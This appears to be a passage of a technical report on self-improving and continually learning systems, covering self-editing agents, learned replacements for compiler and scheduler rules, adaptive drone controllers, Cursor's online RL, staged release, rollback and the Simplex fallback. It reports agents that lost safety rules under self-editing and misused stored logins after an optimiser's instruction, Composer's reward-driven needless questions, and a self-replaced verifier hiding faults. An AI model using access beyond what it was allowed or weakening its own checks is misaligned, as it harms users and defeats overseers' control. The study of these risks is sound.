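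Because the researchers planted most of the deletions, the study does not show how often an agent would propose them itself. The researchers also ran an existing instruction optimiser, GEPA, three times without planting anything. It left every safety rule intact but twice added an instruction to log in with the stored details. With the weaker model, the two agents given this instruction misused logins in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, while the original agent did not misuse them in any of 80 runs.

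Additions can also cause harm in combination, as with the individually approved rules mentioned earlier. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) describes skills that are harmless alone but together lower an agent's success rate.

### Would better tests have prevented the harm?

Shao and colleagues' agents changed to do their tasks better, and the changes did not have to pass a safety test. The results may therefore be weak evidence about a system with stronger checks.

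Some later evidence supports this objection. Mao and colleagues added a program that removes unsafe steps when an agent saves a skill and ranks risky skills lower when the agent looks for one to reuse. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0% of tasks. A version designed to preserve more useful steps cut harm by 16 percentage points and kept task success within 1.3 points of the unguarded agent's. Zhang and colleagues found that full safety testing from the start produced correct programs after 12 rounds of editing, as long as the rules stayed the same. The programs still cost over 43% less to run on average, not counting the cost of testing.

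But the 22 programs that failed under the new permission rules had passed full tests, and the loops studied by So and colleagues lost costly safeguards despite a strict statistical test. How a system uses its test results also matters. In 48 further runs, Zhang and colleagues let the system choose programs from an archive after the rules changed. When it relied on old scores, 22 runs kept using an unsafe program even though each of those archives contained a correct one. When it retested the archive, no chosen programs were unsafe on the original tests, but three were unsafe on a separate set.

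Rejecting every candidate leaves a system unsafe if the incumbent program is already unsafe. The researchers gave two editors the same 42 faulty programs to repair. In 6 cases with one editor and 8 with the other, both proposed repairs failed the tests. In those cases, a rule that kept the incumbent always left the faulty program running, while a fallback to the original program always restored safety. The fallback must also pass the current tests, because a program that was safe under the old rules may not be safe under the new ones.

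To address accumulated losses, So and colleagues tried accepting a change only if the agent stayed safe with each remaining safeguard removed in turn. No loop lost its protection, but task success fell by 35 points in the simulated computer service with tight limits on the number of steps. Freezing only the rule about asking the owner also kept all six loops protected in that service and lowered task success by 5 points, but this requires people to know in advance which safeguard matters most.

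## Replacing hand-written logic: a simulated trial and reports from production

In the experiments on safeguards, agents became less safe when a change deleted a hand-written rule. Some developers remove hand-written logic on purpose because they expect a learned procedure to do the job better. The evidence on how well this works comes from one small simulation and from production systems at Google and X, whose developers measured any gains themselves.

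### A plan to replace every module

The framework Su proposed in February 2026 starts with hand-written modules for thinking, reflection, action, scheduling, learning and verification. It records every prompt, answer and action in order, and learns from these records as it works. When a learned procedure outperforms one of the modules and passes verification, it may replace that module.

Because learning is one of the modules, the system could replace its own learning strategy too. Su's list of what may change includes the records the system learns from, how it writes prompts, how it adjusts the language model's weights, and which language model it uses.

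Before replacing a procedure, the system tests the new one in simulated and controlled conditions, and a language model judges whether it is reliable enough. Basic reboot and recovery functions stay in place so the system can return to a stable state after a critical failure, such as a loss of power. When the system adopts a new way of learning, it keeps the old one for a time and goes back to it if performance falls. Su doesn't specify a passing score for the tests or how long the system should keep the old mechanisms.

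### The simulated trial

Su's only trial covers a small part of this plan. A simulated temperature sensor gives eight readings in sequence, becomes faulty at an unknown moment and stays faulty. Healthy readings lie between 0 and 20 °C and faulty ones between −5 and 25 °C, so a faulty reading can look normal. A language model has to identify when the sensor failed. It can query a control program for readings and the sensor's health status.

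Su ran each of three methods 20 times. The last column gives the time saved as a share of the 32.42 seconds the system needed without learning.

| Method | Mean time | Model calls per run | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 32.42 s | About 4 | – |
| Reuse of records from earlier runs | 26.16 s | About 3 | 19.3% |
| Reuse of records, with generated code replacing fixed logic | 28.37 s | About 1 | 12.5% |

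Su reports that reusing records cut the time by 23.9%, but that figure is the 6.26 seconds saved divided by the shorter time. As a share of the baseline time, the saving is 19.3%.

Both learning methods were significantly faster than no learning. They did not differ significantly from each other, so the trial gives no evidence that replacing the fixed logic made the system faster than reusing records did. The third method needed fewer model calls, but its one call had to produce a whole program. A run with a single call took 28 seconds, while the runs without learning took about 8 seconds per call.

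An average of one call per run also suggests that the system wrote a new program every time. Replacement is attractive mainly because a program that has been written and checked can run again at almost no cost. Su's figures don't appear to include that saving, so they may understate what generated code could do over a longer period.

More seriously, Su doesn't report how often any method named the right moment. A method that guessed quickly would do well on time and model calls. The trial also lacks an obvious comparison. If the health status is available for each moment, an engineer could write a few lines of code that check the eight moments in order and report the first failure, without any model calls.

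The trial doesn't test the more ambitious parts of the framework, because the learning strategy stays the same throughout and nothing goes wrong that would require a rollback. Su's claim that the system keeps running stably while it replaces its own modules is therefore supported only by the design.

### A neural network inside Google's compiler

Google has run learned replacements for hand-written rules in production for several years. One of them replaces a rule in LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe the replacement in *MLGO*.

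The rule decided when to *inline* a function, which means copying its code into the place that calls it. Inlining removes the call and can allow further simplification, but each copy takes up space. The old rule, which engineers had tuned for years, estimated the cost of the copy, added bonuses for favourable circumstances and compared the result with a threshold.

Trofin and colleagues replaced the old rule with a small neural network that takes 11 numbers describing the call and its surroundings and outputs yes or no. They first trained the network to imitate the rule, then improved it by trial and error on more than 28,000 pieces of a Google search application, rewarding it for making programs smaller.

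*MLGO* (Qian and Trofin, 2022), a later account of the same project, reports that the network made programs 3% to 7% smaller. For the C++ code in Fuchsia, a Google operating system, the reduction was 6.3%. A second network decides which value to move out of the processor's registers, its fastest storage, when they run out. It let large data-centre applications answer 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second. *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*, a set of slides by Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues (2022), puts the largest size reduction at Google at 20%, so the gain evidently varies a lot between programs.

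Most of the compiler remained hand-written. Trofin and colleagues made it a rule to replace "heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". A heuristic here is a rule of thumb for choosing among correct options. Hand-written code still checks that inlining is legal, follows any instructions from the programmer, and copies the code. A bad choice by the network can make a program larger or slower, but it doesn't change what the program does. LLVM's *Machine Learning* documentation lists learned replacements for only two decisions, both described here.

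The network does not learn in use. Trofin and colleagues ruled that out because the compiler must give identical output for identical input, which a constantly changing network would prevent. Engineers train the network separately and build it into the compiler, which then goes through its usual release process. In use, MLGO therefore belongs to the first case in the opening section, where nothing adapts until people install a new version.

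The teams that used the compiler seem to have made the decision to adopt the network. Qian and Trofin thank four Fuchsia engineers for "trusting us" and becoming the first customer, and others for helping to deploy MLGO in Google's data-centre applications. Neither account gives a numerical acceptance test.

If the network's choices delay a release, engineers can return to an earlier network or use the hand-written rule for only the affected part of the program. Trofin and colleagues were also exploring a third option, training a special network for the troublesome part within a day. In 2021 they had little experience of such emergencies, so they based these plans on practice in other fields.

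### A one-line rule for Google's data centres

Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, has to avoid stranding resources. If a machine runs out of memory, its idle processors are of no use to the next job. Google DeepMind looked for a better way to rank machines with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic evaluator scores them. The search began from the ranking rule then in production and found this replacement:

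$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 80 GB free, c is 0.5, m is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The rule ranks the first machine higher because on the second the job would take half the free processors but only a tenth of the free memory, leaving too few processors to use the remaining memory.

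As in the compiler, a check separate from the new rule still determines what is allowed. Borg first finds the machines that are available and able to run the job, and the rule only ranks those. A bad ranking can waste capacity, but it cannot put a job on a machine that is too small.

Google's engineers developed the new rule in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the rule then in production, and they released it to every data centre. Google DeepMind (2025) reports an average gain of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources and says the new rule had been in production for over a year. Measurements after the release agreed with the simulator. Google has not said who gave the final approval or how large an advantage the new rule needed.

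The engineers preferred AlphaEvolve's code to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because the code performed better and people could read, debug and predict it. An engineer reading the formula above can see that a job requesting no memory would make it divide by zero, then check whether such jobs exist. A similar fault in a neural network might go unnoticed until one of those jobs arrived.

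Google has since used the same approach in its Spanner database, where new rules for merging stored files cut the amount of data written per request by 20%, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

Readable code can also match a neural network in the compiler. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write an inlining rule in C++, with the same fixed legality checks. In tests on more than ten production programs, the rule reduced size by 8.79% on average, compared with 8.52% for the neural network that Google was using. Chen and colleagues don't report that the rule has replaced the network. The rule has 143 lines, while LLVM's hand-written version has 2,115. But the hand-written version also has to produce fast programs, and they say it is unclear whether a learned rule with both aims would stay so short.

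### X's recommender

The social network X makes the broadest claim. X (2026) says in the documentation for its "For You" feed code that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". PPC Land found the same wording in the first release, in January 2026. A hand-engineered feature is a quantity that engineers choose to calculate and give to the model, such as how often a user replies to a particular author. X now uses a transformer based on its Grok language model to work out what is relevant from the history of what each user liked, answered and shared.

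Social Media Today reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, has gone further and called the system "purely AI", but X's documentation describes a good deal of remaining hand-written logic. Twelve filters remove posts, such as those that are too old, come from a blocked author or contain violence. Other code lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

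The model also doesn't decide what the feed should aim for. It predicts the probability of 15 actions, from liking a post to reporting it, and a formula combines them:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of action i and wᵢ is its weight. The documentation describes no procedure for learning the weights, so people probably set them. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* noted that an earlier release did not appear to include them. X published working weights in August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it, and that the release also contains bonuses for new authors. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, adds that it includes the filter system for problematic content.

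Changing a single weight can reverse the order of the feed, even when the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a copied link, while another has chances of 4% and 0.4%. If only these two actions count, with a weight of 1 for a like and 40 for a copied link, the posts score 0.14 and 0.20, so the second ranks higher. If the weight for a copied link is 10 instead, they score 0.11 and 0.08, so the first ranks higher.

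X's documentation claims that the change simplifies data processing, but it reports no measured gain for users and doesn't name anyone who approved the change. Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it published. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised in July to invite third parties to check this.

### What can go wrong

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, which Sculley and colleagues at Google published in 2015, explains why a learned component can be hard to maintain even when it works well. Technical debt is the future maintenance that a quick solution makes necessary. With learned components, much of this debt doesn't show in the code, because their behaviour also depends on data and on whatever else is connected to them. The paper summarises this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

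Old code is hard to replace partly because it often meets requirements that nobody wrote down. MLGO's network was rewarded for making programs smaller, but the compiler also has to finish in a reasonable time. Trofin and colleagues realised that a misbehaving network might produce correct code that later stages could process only very slowly, so they added a fixed limit on how much inlining may enlarge each part of a program. They anticipated this requirement, but a team replacing a 20-year-old rule may miss some. For example, the sensor monitor's ten-minute wait before an alarm might be there because sensors give false readings when someone opens a window. A learned alarm trained to report faults sooner would drop the wait, and technicians would get call-outs for open windows.

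Other parts of a system may depend on how the old code happened to behave. Sculley and colleagues call these parts undeclared consumers when they use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. If the building's energy manager estimates heating problems from the number of alarms, a better alarm model would make those estimates wrong. X's engineers deliberately protected one such dependency. Their model cannot compare candidate posts with one another, so a post gets the same score in any batch, and the system can store and reuse the score. A model that could compare posts might rank them better, but the stored scores would no longer be reliable.

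Tests also tend to miss rare cases. Even if all 20 of Su's runs with generated code had given the right answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Each run also contained exactly one fault, which was permanent. Generated code that relied on this pattern could pass every test and then report a fault in a healthy sensor.

Staged release and a runtime fallback can limit the damage, but a fallback goes out of date if nobody runs it. The monitor's old ten-minute rule might still call a technician who left last year. LLVM avoids much of this problem because its hand-written inlining rule is still the default unless someone switches the network on, so engineers have a reason to maintain it. Su's framework keeps old mechanisms only temporarily. Leaving old code in place can also be dangerous. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost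 $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code behaved unexpectedly.

Replacing the verifier carries a different risk, because every later replacement depends on it. Suppose the original verifier rejects 90% of faulty procedures but mistakenly approves a successor that rejects only 50%. Five times as many faulty procedures will then get through, yet the system's records would show only a higher pass rate, which looks like progress. The new verifier cannot reveal the problem because it cannot recognise the faults it lets through.

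Su's framework lets learned procedures replace its modules, including the one that does verification. The language model that judges whether procedures are reliable is a weak second check, especially if the same model wrote the procedure and overlooks its own mistake. The operator would need a separate check that the system cannot change, such as a set of procedures with known faults that any new verifier has to reject. The Statistical Gödel Machine protects its scoring rule from candidates for the same reason. Google's two systems avoid the problem because their learned rules choose among options that other code has already approved.

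X's feed is harder to protect in this way. Its filters can remove a post that breaks a rule, but the order of permissible posts can also do harm, and no legality check covers that order.

### Hand-written rules go stale too

Hand-written logic is often unreliable, which weakens these risks as an argument for keeping it. People can tune a compiler's rules on only so many test programs, and Trofin and colleagues expected a network trained on tens of thousands of examples to handle unfamiliar code better. People also have to maintain the rules, which limits how many facts about a program the rules can use. Adjusting an existing rule's settings doesn't solve this, because in the researchers' experience, settings that suit one program often don't suit another.

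Chen and colleagues add that the assumptions behind old rules hold less well as hardware and software become more varied. Some of the rules' complexity may also achieve very little. They used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the rule that decides the order in which LLVM assigns values to registers. The resulting rule gave every value the same priority, and on a large search workload it performed within 0.15% of the intricate hand-written rule.

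Replacing the hand-written rule worked less well for inlining aimed at speed. One language model started from a rule that never inlines, and its rule stopped improving while programs were still 2.4% slower than under LLVM's hand-written rule. A newer model searched for about a week without beating LLVM's rule, and came out ahead, by 0.61%, only when it continued from the older model's best attempt. Decades of manual work had evidently left little to gain on that test.

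Learned procedures also become less effective over time, though the compiler evidence suggests that the decline can be slow. When Trofin and colleagues retested their networks after four months of changes to both the compiler and the programs, the networks had lost some of their advantage but still clearly beat the old rule. The network that Chen and colleagues used for comparison was about two years old and still performed almost as well as the new code.

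Hand-written rules and learned ones are repaired differently when they go out of date. An engineer who corrects a hand-written rule has to find the cause, propose a change and check that it doesn't make other programs worse, often several times over. With a network, the engineer can add the failed case to the training data and retrain it, which Trofin and colleagues found possible within a day on one powerful machine. If that doesn't work, someone has to guess what information the network lacks, without being able to see how it reaches its decisions. Doerfert and colleagues warn in their slides that machine learning is "not a magical silver bullet" and that its results may need further analysis.

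A fair test would therefore compare the new model with the old rule's actual record. Before replacing the sensor monitor's ten-minute wait, the operator could count how many of last year's call-outs were for sensors that recovered in the eleventh or twelfth minute, and how many real faults did damage during the wait. If nobody has counted, the old rule may be no safer than the model that would replace it. The same count would give the new model a standard to meet.

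## Field tests, release checks and rules for systems that keep changing

Google's compiler network and Borg's ranking rule stay fixed between releases, so engineers can test the exact version that will run. A drone in gusty wind must adapt within moments, and a bad adaptation can crash it. Researchers have tested adaptive flight controllers on real drones in laboratories and, more briefly, outdoors. These tests expose the controllers to delays and motor limits that simulations can leave out, but none of the drones was in commercial service.

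### Neural-Fly

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, describe a controller for quadrotors, which are drones with four rotors. It predicts the force that the wind adds to the drone's known physics, then cancels it. The prediction is

$$\hat f = \phi(q,\dot q)\,\hat a$$

where q is the drone's position and q̇ its velocity. The neural network φ turns the drone's motion into a set of features, and the coefficients â determine how much each feature counts. Researchers train φ before the flight and then freeze it. In flight, only the coefficients adapt to the wind.

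The team collected training data by flying a drone for two minutes at each of six steady wind speeds, from zero to 6.1 metres per second. For each wind speed, the inner loop finds the coefficients that best fit one batch of data. The outer loop then adjusts φ to reduce the prediction error on another batch from the same wind speed, using a meta-gradient that passes through the fitted coefficients. Training took five minutes on a desktop computer.

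A drone leans into the wind, so φ could infer the wind from the drone's tilt and memorise the forces for the six training winds. To discourage this, a second network learns to identify the wind from φ's output, and the outer loop trains φ to make that hard. This pushes information about the particular wind into the coefficients, which can change in flight.

The coefficients follow the rule

$$\frac{d\hat a}{dt} = P\phi^\top\big(R^{-1}e + s\big) - \lambda\hat a, \qquad e = y - \phi\hat a$$

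Here y is the measured force, so e is the error in the predicted force. The variable s combines the drone's errors in position and velocity, P acts as the step size, and R reflects how noisy the force measurements are. The e term corrects the force prediction, the s term corrects departures from the planned path, and the last term pulls the coefficients gently towards zero. For example, if there is only one feature, with a value of 2 and a coefficient of 1, the predicted force is 2 newtons. If the measured force is 3 newtons, the e term raises the coefficient towards 1.5.

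### What the stability theorem covers

O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

$$\sup_t\big[\,C_1\lVert d\rVert + C_2\lVert\epsilon\rVert + C_3(\lambda\lVert a\rVert + \lVert\dot a\rVert)\,\big]$$

In this limit, d is the part of the wind force that the features cannot reproduce with any coefficients, ε is the measurement noise, and ȧ is how fast the ideal coefficients change as the wind changes. Pulling the coefficients towards zero adds the term λ‖a‖, which remains even in a steady wind. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants that depend on the design.

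The theorem assumes that the planned path has bounded derivatives, the measurement noise is bounded, and the drone obeys the stated equations of motion. In those equations, the controller can apply any force it calculates. Real motors have limits, and O'Connell and colleagues say that flight near those limits needs more research. Control is also continuous in the equations, but the real controller ran 50 times a second, with a delay of at least 15 milliseconds and often as much as 30.

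The theorem therefore supports the first part of operational stability (bounded internal values) more directly than the second (performance within a stated tolerance). An operator would need to know d to convert the limit into centimetres, and d may be large in a wind unlike those in training.

In flight tests, the drone flew six laps of a figure-eight in a wind tunnel under each condition. The table gives its average position error in centimetres.

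| Wind (m/s) | Standard controller | L1 | INDI | Neural-Fly without learned features | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 11.1 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Varying from 6.1 to 10.9 | 28.2 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 6.9 |

The standard controller corrects for wind only slowly. L1 and INDI, two established adaptive methods, estimate the extra force directly from recent measurements. Neural-Fly had the lowest error in every wind condition, including those in the last three rows, where the wind was mostly or entirely stronger than in training.

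Its average error was 35% lower than INDI's, but the advantage fell from 54% in still air to 14% in the strongest wind. The method in the fifth column uses the same adaptation rule with constant features, so comparing it with the last column isolates the benefit of the learned features. At 12.1 m/s, the learned features reduced the error from 11.2 cm to 8.7 cm. Features learned from a different, lighter drone gave an error of 9.4 cm, which suggests that φ captures something general about quadrotors.

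Outdoors, with satellite positioning instead of the laboratory's cameras, the average error was 7.5 cm in wind of up to 4.9 m/s. This is a useful check on the laboratory results, though the wind was gentler than most of the winds in the tunnel.

### Later flight tests

Neural-Fly's training assumes that researchers can hold each wind steady while they collect data. *Hierarchical Meta-learning-based Adaptive Controller* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this assumption. Its controller, HMAC, adds the outputs of two networks. One learns the effects of disturbances that researchers can control, such as the fan setting, and the other learns the effects of those they cannot, such as turbulence. Each network has its own coefficients, which adapt in flight. The controller is called hierarchical because the two networks are trained in turn, but it has no extra level of learning in flight.

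Researchers tested HMAC on a 41-gram drone in front of three box fans. It had 25% less error than Neural-Fly on a figure-eight and 29% less on a wavy path. A standard controller and INDI both crashed on the wavy path. Neural-Fly completed it with the original air plate attached to the drone but crashed with a different one. HMAC stayed in the air with the different plate.

The crash is consistent with Neural-Fly's theorem. The new plate may have made d large, or the motors may have reached their limits. A drone can hit the floor while its position error is still within a large theoretical bound. Xie and colleagues ran both controllers themselves and reported one score for each controller on each path, so the size of HMAC's advantage is uncertain.

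In *Unified Meta-Representation and Feedback Calibration for General Disturbance Estimation*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026) train their features in simulation on randomly generated disturbances. The features use the last few moments of motion instead of a single instant. In flight, the controller adapts the coefficients and uses feedback to correct its force estimate. The quadrotor flew with a hanging load of about 12% of its mass and then through turbulence from several fans, although training had included neither combination of disturbances.

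Testing the inner loop alone is not enough. When a drone recalculated the best coefficients from recent data at every moment, its force estimates were the most accurate, but it oscillated in flight. Yang and colleagues attribute the oscillation to the attitude controller, which tilts the drone and could not keep up with such rapid changes. They left this version out of the control test in strong wind, although it had performed best in simulation at both estimation and control.

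The most ambitious of these tests comes from the University of Zurich. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, update three things between stretches of flight: a model of how the drone moves, the neural network that controls it, and the pace at which it flies a given route. The pace depends on a number α, where doubling α doubles the time for the route. The system adjusts α to reduce

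$$\lambda_{\text{speed}}\,\alpha + \lambda_{\text{safe}}\sum_k \Psi(\mathcal E_k - \mathcal E_{\text{th}})$$

Here 𝓔ₖ is the predicted tracking error at moment k, 𝓔_th is a limit that people set, and Ψ is a smooth penalty that is near zero well below the limit and rises steadily above it. While the drone tracks accurately, the first term dominates, so the drone speeds up. When errors approach the limit, the penalty slows it down.

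In about 100 seconds of flight, the drone's top speed on a back-and-forth route rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s. When the researchers clipped its propellers and added a load equal to 31% of its mass, the system found a new, lower top speed. On an inspection route with a fan blowing, the time fell from 12 seconds to 7.

These flights relied on a motion-capture system to locate the drone and a powerful desktop computer to do the learning. The penalty discourages large errors but does not rule them out, and the paper contains no stability theorem. The method changes only the pace along a fixed path, so avoiding an obstacle would need another mechanism.

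### Did the learning strategy change in flight?

A robot can perform better after an update without having learned a better way of updating. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of improvement by whether a system "revises and continues using the process that produces updates". By that standard, none of these drones changed its learning strategy in flight.

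| System | What changed in flight | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-Fly | Coefficients and their step sizes | The feature network and the formulas for both |
| HMAC | Two sets of coefficients and their step sizes | Both networks and the formulas |
| Yang and colleagues | Coefficients and a feedback correction | The feature network and the correction rule |
| Ren and colleagues | Drone model, control network and pace | The three update rules and the error limit |

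Neural-Fly is a borderline case because its step size, P, varies. A fixed formula increases P for coefficients about which recent flight has given little information and decreases it for the others. The formula isn't an outer loop because it doesn't use any measure of how well earlier adaptation worked.

The pace of Ren and colleagues' drone is also a partial exception. Flying faster produces data about faster flight, and choosing data is part of the learning strategy. But the system sets the pace to balance speed against tracking error, and does not measure whether the resulting data helped it learn.

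Adapting more of the network does not change this either. *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees* (He, Choudhary and Shi, 2024) describes a controller that updates every weight of a neural network in flight. In real flights through changing wind, it did 19% to 39% better than several alternatives. All of those weights are task parameters, and the researchers designed the rule that updates them.

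Meta-learning can also replace user-chosen update rates with learned ones, as in *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025). In robotics, this learning often happens offline, before the robot adapts to its surroundings. Xie and colleagues leave updating the networks themselves during operation to future work.

### Cursor's models learn from live use

Cursor's coding assistants provide evidence from everyday use, although the company made all the measurements. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes an effort to reduce unwanted suggestions.

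The reward shows how people control what Tab learns. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns 0. If the user will accept with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A model that maximises this reward will make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The engineers could change that threshold by choosing different rewards. The real reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and the opportunity to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

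The training method uses the current model's actions to estimate how to change the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh data from it. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The benefit was mainly fewer interruptions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain do not describe an acceptance test for individual versions of Tab.

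Composer, which handles longer coding tasks, has a slower cycle of about five hours that includes checks before release. Jackson and colleagues report the following changes for Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
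| Response delay | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the desired direction, but the company gives no error margins. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than whether the user accepted it, since people sometimes accept code and delete it later.

A five-hour cycle allows nearly five releases a day, or about 1,750 a year. If each release made Composer 0.01% worse, far too little for an ordinary evaluation to detect, Composer would be about 16% worse after a year. This would be an example of the bio-creep described earlier. Statistical error budgets would also become very strict after so many tests.

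Composer's two known faults, broken tool commands and needless clarifying questions, both came from the reward rule. In both cases, engineers changed the learning strategy by correcting that rule. People also choose which user reactions count, which evaluations a candidate must pass, and what qualifies as a significant regression. The company does not say whether a person approves each version.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to slow as agents take on longer tasks. Composer now usually gets feedback from the user within an hour of suggesting an edit. If users return only every few hours, a bad version could do more work before its effects appear in the data.

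### One candidate's path to release

Large software services commonly release changes in stages, each reaching more people than the last. For example, suppose the sensor monitor's manufacturer looks after 200 buildings and wants the monitor to adjust its threshold in quarter-degree steps instead of half-degree steps. This changes the learning strategy, so each stage has to test how the threshold moves as well as where it starts.

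The manufacturer first replays a year of recorded readings with both step sizes. This tests whether the threshold stays within bounds, say 1 °C to 10 °C, and gives a first estimate of performance. But technicians inspected mainly the sensors that the old version flagged. If the candidate flags a sensor that nobody inspected, the manufacturer cannot tell from the records whether the flag was correct. Replaying conversations with a coding assistant has the same weakness, because the users were replying to the old model.

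**Shadow running.** Next, the candidate receives live readings and does everything except call a technician. This tests whether it meets its constraints under real conditions, such as reacting within ten minutes when hundreds of sensors report at once, and whether the threshold stays bounded on current data.

Shadow running can give misleading results for a system that learns. When the candidate raises a false alarm in shadow mode, no technician visits, so it gets no correction and its threshold doesn't rise as it would in use. The manufacturer could send technicians to a random sample of the sensors where the two versions disagree. For Composer, shadow running would not show whether users keep an edit, because they would never see it. Jackson and colleagues consider the user the hardest part of Composer's environment to simulate, which is why they train on live use.

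The manufacturer then gives the candidate a small share of traffic by letting it control ten randomly chosen buildings. Only this stage tests how the candidate performs when its own effects are included, such as its influence on which sensors technicians inspect and what the monitor learns from them. The trial also has to include a change of season.

**Stop conditions.** The manufacturer decides what will end the trial before it starts. Some conditions should end it at once, such as a threshold above 10 °C or a single late alarm. Others need more evidence. Suppose the ten buildings have 50 faults a month and the old version misses 2% of them. The manufacturer will stop the trial if the candidate misses four or more faults in the first month. If the candidate is as good as the old version, the trial will stop by mistake about 2% of the time. If the candidate misses 6% of faults, three times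 as many, the trial will stop only about 35% of the time.

After six months and 300 faults, a limit of 12 missed faults would also cause a mistaken stop about 2% of the time but would detect the worse candidate about 95% of the time. A small trial protects most buildings while it runs, but it needs time to detect even a large decline. The manufacturer would also have to inspect more sensors than usual, or it would never learn of many missed faults.

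**Rollback.** The fourth part of operational stability is that people can restore the system after a bad change. Before wider release, the manufacturer should test this by restoring the monitor in one trial building and checking that it behaves as it did before the change.

### What a rollback has to restore

Restoring the old program is usually enough to undo a bad update in a fixed system, but it may not be in a system that learns, because the bad version has also changed what the old one will learn from.

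The *optimiser state* is easy to overlook. Many optimisers keep a running record of recent changes and continue partly in the same direction. Suppose the monitor used such a method and repeated 90% of its previous change at each step. A bad candidate raised the threshold by 0.5 °C in its last update, and the operator then restored the threshold to 3 °C but left the record in place. The next changes would be 0.45 °C, 0.405 °C and so on, and without new evidence they would add up to

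$$0.5 \times \frac{0.9}{1-0.9} = 4.5$$

The threshold would drift back up to 7.5 °C, even though the operator had restored the correct value.

Memory can bring a fault back in a similar way. If an agent has stored a hundred cases in which it gave unjustified refunds, the old version will find them after a rollback and may copy them. The operator also needs to restore the earlier memory or remove every entry that the bad version influenced.

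After a rollback, Cursor can't train Tab on data from the withdrawn version, because the training method works only with actions from the model it is updating. An operator also has to restore or correct the learning strategy. If Cursor had restored Composer's earlier weights without changing the reward, the model could have learned again to put off risky edits.

A workable snapshot therefore includes the task parameters, memory, recent training data, optimiser state and learning strategy, saved at the same moment. It should also record the versions of the surrounding software and evaluations in use. Useful evidence collected after the snapshot, such as technicians' records of real faults, can be kept separately and added back once someone has checked it.

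Restoring a snapshot cannot undo effects outside the system. For example, users may have built on code that Composer wrote. Small early stages and quick stop conditions limit such harm better than a rollback can.

### The Simplex architecture

A rollback may take minutes or hours, but a drone heading for a wall needs help within a fraction of a second. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, provides a fallback that is always ready. It has three parts:

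- An advanced controller does the work in normal conditions. It can be complex, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- A simpler controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it can keep the system safe from a known range of states.
- A monitor checks the state of the system and hands control to the simpler controller before the system leaves that range.

The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the simpler controller can still prevent an accident. The monitor must switch to that controller while the system is far enough inside the region to stay there until the controller takes effect, whatever happens in the meantime.

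Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at speed v. The simpler controller can brake at a rate a, and the advanced controller could at worst accelerate towards the wall at a rate b. Let τ be the longest time from one check until the simpler controller could take over after the next. The drone can safely continue only if its distance from the wall is more than

$$v\tau + \tfrac12 b\tau^2 + \frac{(v+b\tau)^2}{2a}$$

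The first two terms are the distance covered before the switch takes effect, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed.

At 5 m/s, with braking and acceleration both at 5 m/s², the drone needs 2.5 m to stop if braking starts at once. If τ is 0.2 seconds, the formula gives 4.7 m. A monitor that waited until the drone was 3 m away would act too late, even though it was checking the right quantity.

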